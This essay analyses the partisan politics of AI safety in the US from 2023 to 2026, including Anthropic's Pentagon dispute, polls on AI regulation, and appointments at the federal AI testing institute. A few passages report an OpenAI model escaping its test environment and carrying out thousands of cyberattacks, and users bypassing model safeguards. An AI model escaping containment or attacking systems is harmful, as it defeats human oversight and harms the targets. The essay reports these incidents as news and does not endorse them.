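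The claim that AI safety rules favor incumbents is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued in 2023 that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers. Venkatasubramanian and other experts disputed this, and a company can pay more to comply and still gain if the rules keep new rivals out. Whether a law favors incumbents therefore depends on how it is drafted. Anthropic's Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53, a law on transparency and whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said that thresholds could protect start-ups and that a single federal standard would be better. This record doesn't fit a plan to shut out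 small competitors particularly well, though a safety law can also improve the image of a company that markets itself as the safe choice.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking" their concerns. Liron Shapira, a commentator who wants much stronger action on AI, agreed that the staff were worried but thought the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. Both Anthropic's staff and their accusers can be sincere and still have financial interests. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) charges that Sacks, who has extensive AI investments, steered policy to the industry's benefit.

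### How Anthropic came to stand for the field

The accusation fit Anthropic better than any of its rivals. Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and its founders had personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a post he later deleted. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* added up political donations by Amodei, board members and investors. It also listed two officials who had moved to Anthropic from the Biden administration: Tarun Chhabra, from the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic aide who had been the first director of the US AI Safety Institute.

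The $174 million is a misleading measure of the company's politics. Amodei himself gave about $214,000, or about 0.12% of the total. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, gave more than $20 million before he joined the board, and Moskovitz gave $38 million of his own money to a pro-Harris group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also donated to Biden and had once compared Trump to Hitler. Altman later said that watching Trump more carefully had changed his mind, and he got on well with the administration, so a history of giving to Democrats evidently did not rule out a good relationship with it.

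Anthropic also made some conciliatory gestures, supporting the White House's AI Action Plan and sending executives to its events. Yet a former Trump official, speaking anonymously, called the company a "safe haven for Biden officials" and linked it to effective altruism and "woke AI". The official thus made one complaint out of the company's staffing, its donors' philosophy, its criticism of Trump and the supposed slant of its chatbot.

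Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a different issue, the terms of its contracts, which prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. He met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. No American company had received that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

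Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. In August 2026 District Judge Rita Lin held that the designation was unlawful. She wrote that national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company it called dangerous (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, under a different statute. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a national security risk. In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which Morse thought the full court would probably grant (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

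Party explains some of this, but not much. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court majority, but George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen Henderson. The dispute was over who controls military uses of AI, and the Pentagon made new agreements with Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth did make it ideological when he told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The government's lawyers made much the same point that safety researchers have made for years, arguing that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

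A later dispute came closer to attaching a partisan label to an expert. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, after Amazon's chief executive warned that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was and enlisted a cybersecurity specialist to support its position. Axios' *"They screwed us"* reports that officials saw the specialist as a "radical Democrat" and resented the choice. But they also complained that Anthropic had ignored a security problem and communicated badly. The company said it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable.

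### Republicans who warn about AI

The clearest vote across party lines came on July 1, 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill the House had passed. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment. Senators agreed less than the count suggests, since Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Senators also had reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as protecting children, musicians and the powers of the states. Still, most Republicans were evidently not committed to stopping all AI regulation.

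In December 2025 Trump tried again, calling for "only One Rulebook" in place of separate state laws, which annoyed many of his supporters, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. His officials then pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Because these Republicans wanted the rules, the conflict is hard to explain by party alone.

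Populists on the right have been the most vocal. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed licensing advanced AI with Blumenthal in 2023. In May 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other allies urged the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Their proposal went further than the voluntary testing that the House Science Committee approved the next month. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the administration to consider AI that improves itself without human help (Bloomberg, *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says*, 2026). Sacks's allies would normally associate that concern with "doomers".

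Campaign money also goes to both parties. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state rules. Its main opponent, Public First, is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026. Both groups support Democrats and Republicans. However, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has endorsed an operation of more than $100 million that aims to advance Trump's own AI agenda and punish candidates who favor tougher regulation. Such spending would tie the dispute more closely to loyalty to the president.

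### The reversals of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Officials who had dismissed such warnings took this one seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model, according to PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*. Within weeks, Mythos had prompted the White House to consider a formal government review of new models, two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

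The old vocabulary soon returned. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump shortly before he postponed the planned order in May. Axios' *AI+ Government* quoted a source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", although officials in Trump's own White House had prepared it. In June Trump signed a voluntary version, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The administration had nonetheless moved some way toward Biden's concerns.

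Trump kept changing his emphasis. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, he said, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump told a cheering audience at a conference run by Sacks's podcast that fears of catastrophe were a "hoax", and he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

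Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Brockman also signed. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. His position by then was roughly that companies should manage the danger without being forced to.

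Also in September, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Left-wing politicians had taken up the extinction warning that left-leaning academics had called a distraction three years earlier.

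### Partisan, factional or attached to a company?

Until the summer of 2026, the label was mainly factional. Those who used "doomer" as an insult were mostly technology investors, executives and officials close to them, and their targets included other members of Trump's coalition as well as Democrats. If the label had followed party lines, it should have spared the Republicans who drafted the May order and harmed Altman, a former Democratic donor who also called for safety measures to catch up with the technology. The administration delayed one of OpenAI's models but never blacklisted the company.

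Anthropic acquired its own political label, which shaped how officials treated the company more than any general view of AI risk did. But hostility to Anthropic can't explain the attacks on Open Philanthropy and Horizon, or Vance's speech in Paris, which came a year before the Pentagon dispute. For officials inclined to believe Sacks, Anthropic was the most convenient example of a network they already distrusted.

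The label has become more partisan since September. Staff at AI companies told Basu they feared that warning about catastrophe would come to signal opposition to Trump. Sanders's bill adds to that danger, because Republicans grew more skeptical about climate change after hearing from prominent Democrats, and Sanders is one of the politicians Republican voters know best.

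## Whether voters have taken up the labels

Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters want more regulation of AI, so voters are much less divided than the officials, investors and politicians who argue over "doomers". But voters disagree along party lines about whether the current government can regulate AI and, increasingly, about the companies that build it.

Worry about AI, support for rules, trust in the regulator and liking for AI companies do not necessarily go together. For example, a Republican may fear AI but trust Trump to deal with it, while a Democrat may want strict rules but doubt that Trump's appointees would enforce them. Someone else may dislike OpenAI for its good relations with the White House and have no opinion about humans losing control of AI. National polls also rarely include questions about AI safety researchers, so they measure partisan differences in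 opinion about AI rather than whether voters attach partisan labels to the experts.

### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and counted independents who lean toward a party as supporters of that party.

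Before 2025, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. Republican concern then fell while Democratic concern kept rising, so the agreement between the parties in the 2025 survey may have been temporary. A year later, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, almost the same as in 2025, according to McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 people. But concern among adults under 30 had risen from 39% in 2024 to 55%.

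Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans on other questions asked in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 people, conducted between February 17 and March 20, in which Democrats were 12 percentage points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a larger gap, of 22 points, on the speed of AI development. Its figures come from interviews with 2,140 adults on September 24–28 by AP-NORC, a polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

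These gaps may have opened since June 2025, or the questions may measure different things. Trump opposes slowing AI down, so people asked about speed may also be judging his policy, not only the technology. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. That question is closer to the catastrophic risks that Sacks's allies dismiss, although few people would call human control unimportant. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and would rather slow development than stop it.

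### Support for rules

Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Most Democrats (77%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (53%) said too little. Another 39% of Republicans said about the right amount, and Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to say too much (7% compared with 9%). Trump was president at the time of the survey, in early 2026, so some of the 24-point gap in "too little" answers probably reflects what people thought of him.

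The gap was smaller when pollsters asked about regulation without asking people to grade the government. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found a 13-point gap in October. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safety rules, the parties were never more than five points apart on the main proposals (Cawley, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026).

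| Answer (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 47% | 35% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 34% | Navigator Research |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
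| AI industry needs regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | Cawley |
| Guaranteed "off" switch | 88% | 83% | Cawley |
| Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% | Cawley |
| Don't build until controllable | 84% | 83% | Cawley |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Cawley |

AIPI is an advocacy group that chooses its own poll questions, and it is hard to object to an off switch in the abstract. Its figures are therefore better evidence that the parties hold similar views than that 80% of voters would back a particular bill. Polls that mention a trade-off still find broad support for caution. In *Fox News Poll*, Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. In a later Fox News poll, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Answers to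 that question differed more by age than by party, with 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over choosing protection.

Party differences are larger when AI touches on older disputes, as they were among state legislators in 2021. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans gave higher priority to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

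### Trust in the regulator

In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted it "a lot" or "some". Democrats evidently had no general objection to regulators, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans.

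In 2024, while Biden was president, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the gap had reversed, with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacking confidence, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which used a sample of 5,119 adults. Still, most people in both parties lacked confidence in both years, which suggests that many doubt the government's competence whoever runs it.

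When voters are asked which party would handle AI better, their answers depend heavily on the choices offered. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. When AP-NORC let people answer "neither", 39% did, and only about half of each party's supporters chose their own party.

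Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) emphasizes that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it is still large, and the gap on prescription drug costs was only one point wider. Many people seem to answer out of party loyalty when a question names politicians, even on a subject where they have few settled opinions.

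Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they trusted most to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry were the most common choice, picked by 48%, compared with 33% for a new federal agency and 21% for AI companies. This is mildly encouraging for technical advisers, although "independent expert" is an attractive description, and a named person with known donors might be trusted less.

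### Liking for AI companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks well-known companies by a reputation score. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. These are points on an index rather than percentages of people, so we can't compare them directly with the gaps in other polls. Pew also found a widening gap between the parties. In 2024, about 60% of each party had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats felt that way.

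Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point, even though it is the company that officials most often attacked as left-wing. Axios published the ranking after Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military uses. If Republican voters had adopted their leaders' view of the company, they should have scored it much lower than Democrats did. One reason they didn't may be that few people know much about Anthropic. In February 2026, only 6% of adults told Pew that they used its chatbot Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. The result is still evidence that a label can circulate in Washington for months without reaching most voters.

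### Do opinions follow power?

In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) raises the possibility that people like a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. Since April 18, 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 American adults each day through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which Jones converts to scores from −3 to +3. By May 31, 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

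In the monthly averages, Republican support passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump's election, and remained higher. The parties' trends diverged by a statistically significant amount. Support in the whole sample rose until about April 2025 and then declined. It averaged 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey and 0.46 in the last 30.

A daily series can date a change that an annual poll would miss, but this one covers only one transfer of power, and other things happened at about the same time. Jones suggests that Republicans may have liked AI's growing commercialization, or that Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's association with it. The sample is only about 330 people a month before Jones divides it by party, so the real crossing could have come somewhat earlier or later. Because different people answer each day, the series also can't distinguish Republicans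 who changed their minds about AI from AI enthusiasts who became Republicans. Prolific's volunteers also aren't a representative sample of the country.

Pew's figures on confidence in the government fit well with the idea that views on AI depend on which party holds the White House, since both parties moved in the expected direction after it changed hands. Its figures on worry fit less well. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, under a Democratic president, and by only another 5 points by June 2025. Control of government probably affects whom people trust to manage AI more than it affects how much they worry about it.

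Jones plans to collect data until at least June 2027, which will allow a further test. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), but Trump remains president. Democratic support for AI should therefore recover relative to Republican support if control of Congress matters, but not if only the presidency does.

### Party differences that come from jobs and education

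A raw gap between the parties may have little to do with politics, because Democrats and Republicans tend to have different jobs and levels of education. Bloom and Makridis (2026) show this for AI use at work in *The Politics of AI*, using data from the Gallup Workforce Panel. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent use. When they compared people with the same level of education, the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also compared people within the same occupations and industries, the estimate put Republicans slightly ahead.

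Expectations of job loss didn't follow this pattern. Bloom and Makridis found no significant party difference through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by the first quarter of 2026 that differences in occupation and education did not explain. The gap could be an early sign that beliefs about AI are dividing by party, but one quarter is a short period. Democrats are presumably more pessimistic, since 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans in the Annenberg survey worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI.

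The other polls mostly report raw gaps, so the same caution applies to them. In Navigator's poll, for example, the share of people more anxious than hopeful about AI was 11 points higher among women than among men, a gap almost as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans. Since women are more likely than men to be Democrats, some of the party gap may reflect gender rather than party.

Politicians could still appeal to voters' beliefs about who gains and loses from AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, who surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers asked about prices, product quality and jobs, then used a statistical method to group people by patterns in their answers, and found four sets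 of beliefs. People who expected AI to replace workers and harm consumers preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education.

These beliefs correlated with existing political preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit the division. That prediction is reasonable, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether party loyalty shaped the beliefs or whether people's circumstances shaped both.

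### Messages for conservatives and liberals

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to arguments about AI. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

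For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation. They preferred specific measures, such as government tests and mandatory incident reports, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted the government would enforce them competently. Conservatives were more worried than liberals about China, and most of the conservative men who feared China wouldn't restrain itself favored a binding international agreement.

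The contrast suggests that conservatives objected more to who was giving the warning than to the warning itself. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Small focus groups also can't measure how common a reaction is among voters. In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign for testing may not need to convince voters that AI could cause extinction.

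### After September and the midterms

Public attention to AI rose quickly in the autumn. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and the share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026 and 21% in October. Inflation was still far ahead, at 61%. Opinion on the speed of AI development hardly changed over a similar period. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but people seem to have become more concerned about something that already worried most of them.

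In the November midterms, the main AI issue was data centers, the large, power-hungry buildings that house AI computers. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, only 1% said AI had driven their vote, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority called data centers a top issue. Both results can be true, since a voter may care a good deal about a local data center and still choose a candidate because of prices.

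Voters could still come to associate AI with a party because of data centers. Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group, said an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The sponsor has an interest in that result, and the question was about data centers, not the dangers of AI models. Republicans also had doubts before the election. In the Annenberg survey, 38% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area and 28% supported them, while 57% of Democrats opposed them and 17% supported them.

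### How far voters are divided

Republican voters have not adopted the position of the most prominent critics of AI safety. In AP-NORC's September poll, which began less than two weeks after Trump called fears of catastrophe a "hoax", 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump's remarks may have reduced their concern somewhat, but AP-NORC had no earlier figure for comparison. In the AIPI poll, Republicans' views on compulsory testing were closer to those of Cantwell and Bannon than to the White House's.

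Voters divide most clearly by party on trust, which matters more to an evaluation institute than worry does. A Democrat and a Republican who both want AI models tested may disagree about whether to believe the results, depending on which party's appointees ran the tests. Pew's figures reversed between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that the two could swap positions after the next change of president.

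## Appointments and removals at the US AI testing institute

If voters judge test results by whose appointees ran the tests, how officials choose those appointees matters a good deal. Officials filling a technical post consider a candidate's skills, but also who has employed them, who has funded their research and whom they know. Partisan labels can affect hiring through these connections, and one connection that a senior official dislikes can outweigh an excellent technical record.

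AI testing is especially exposed to this because few people have experience in it. Many of those who do gained it at the companies that build the most capable models, or at non-profits that depend on donors such as Open Philanthropy. An official who refused everyone with such a connection would have few candidates.

Some connections to AI companies justify caution. A director who owned shares in Anthropic could profit from being lenient with its models. Ethics rules normally require officials to sell such shares or stay out of decisions about the company. But a candidate can't undo a past job, so an objection to the job itself can only end in rejection. If nobody tries the usual remedies, or if officials overlook similar connections in candidates they consider politically friendly, a partisan label becomes a more likely explanation for the rejection than ethics.

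### The RAND grant

The institute's first dispute over associations concerned an organization, and Democrats and Republicans took the same side. On December 14, 2023, the three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to NIST about research grants that the new AI Safety Institute planned to make. They wanted NIST to award the grants openly and to hold AI safety researchers to ordinary scientific standards. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about definitions, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023).

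The lawmakers also had a more specific complaint about how NIST handled its funding plans, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. A spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, said NIST staff told the committee on November 2 that they intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

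The lawmakers did not name either group. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that one of the groups was RAND. They also said people on the committee were worried about RAND's links to Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk. Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny RAND's involvement, and NIST replied that it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process. A footnote in the letter gives the anonymous account some independent support, as it cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review.

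The lawmakers' public complaint was about grant procedure and scientific quality. The complaint about donors came from unnamed people, one of whom worked in an industry the institute would be testing. Neither complaint was partisan. Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who signed the letter, later sponsored the bill to authorize the institute, so he evidently had doubts about the research without objecting to the institute.

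Nine months after the House letter, Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used much the same connections to make a case against the Democrats. Less than eight weeks before the presidential election, he wrote to RAND's head, Jason Matheny, about Open Philanthropy's grants, Matheny's place on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and RAND's role in drafting Biden's executive order. Cruz tied these connections to an alleged campaign by "the Biden-Harris administration" to censor social media. He also referred to NIST's "woke" safety standards and wrote that leaders of the organizations and companies involved were funding Harris's campaign.

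Cruz also asked RAND to identify everyone there who had advised the government on the order, everyone it had since hired from the federal government, and everyone whom another organization had paid for work at RAND since Biden took office. Senators may reasonably ask who helped write an executive order, but an official could also use such a list to screen people by association without reading anything they had written.

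### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

Before NIST announced Paul Christiano as head of AI safety in April 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a view that gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed the hiring through without anyone knowing. The choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, although the post was not political.

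The claim of a revolt comes from "at least two" anonymous sources who, according to VentureBeat, had direct knowledge of the situation. VentureBeat did not specify whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, and skeptical readers soon pointed out both gaps. If only one or two people were threatening to resign, talk of a crisis was misleading. The threats may still have been real, because a NIST employee who spoke to a reporter would have good reason to hide where they worked.

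Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment. Biden had ordered the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other things, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for those tasks. The US Department of Commerce assigned him to design and run tests of frontier models, the most capable of their time, with a focus on abilities that matter for national security. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. That background suited him better to testing models than to judging the details of a weapon, and the institute would need other specialists for that work.

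Kaushik also had some sympathy for the critics. NIST was known for careful measurement, and he understood why its scientists would be apprehensive about a program to evaluate "hypothetical risks". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made NIST's best scientists quit. He did not object to the speed, since the order's deadlines required quick hiring.

This dispute did not follow party lines. The reported objection came from inside a science agency under a Democratic administration, and it resembled the complaints of academics who thought effective altruists neglected bias and misinformation. Any label involved was for a movement, not a party. Some of the anger may have had another source, because scientists can resent a secretary who imposes a senior colleague on them, whatever that colleague believes. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, so the objection did not outweigh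 the technical record in this case.

### Elizabeth Kelly and the threatened layoffs

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. The change of government is enough to explain it, because people who come from a president's White House staff often leave when the president does. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, according to Meyer (2025), *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*.

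Later that month, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. It was targeting people still on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal agencies. Most staff at the AI Safety Institute and at the office that subsidized semiconductor factories were on probation because both offices were so new. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that employees in these two offices in particular were preparing for dismissal.

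A cut based on length of service would have affected the institute severely even if nobody in the government disliked its work. But both offices ran programs from the Biden years, so officials who wanted to undo those programs would have chosen the same people. We could distinguish between the two explanations if we knew whether the institute's longer-serving staff were also at risk, or whether new employees elsewhere in NIST were safer. The administration was making similar cuts at many agencies, which favors length of service as the explanation.

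The institute's origins under Biden evidently didn't put off every senior Republican. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, didn't sound as if he wanted to close it. At his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier, he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he was excited to oversee them. The institute survived, and in May the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China asked Lutnick to give it a larger role in helping the government understand and predict China's progress in AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role*, 2025).

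Kelly later joined Anthropic, which had an obvious use for her experience. People who leave regulators often work for the industry they knew, but critics can use such a job to cast doubt on earlier decisions. To show a conflict of interest, they would need evidence that Kelly expected the job while she was director, or that she favored the company. Without it, her move is better evidence of where people with this expertise find work than of how she ran the institute.

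### Collin Burns's few days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He held the job for four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign, and that they removed him after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

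The Commerce Department gave a blander account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said it had selected another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction".

The two accounts differ mainly on whether Burns ever held the post. The Daily Signal, the conservative news site that published Mitchell's story, first reported that Burns would leave the center, then corrected this. The Associated Press later described him as a director whom the government hired and then fired. The accounts are compatible on the cause. Employers seldom look for someone else once their first choice has begun the paperwork, and the department praised Fall's scientific leadership without explaining why it had changed its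 mind about Burns.

The Post's account also implies that the Commerce Department and the White House judged Burns's career differently. The department chose him even though it almost certainly knew that Anthropic was his most recent employer, and the White House objected afterward. This suggests that the administration had no settled rule against former Anthropic staff.

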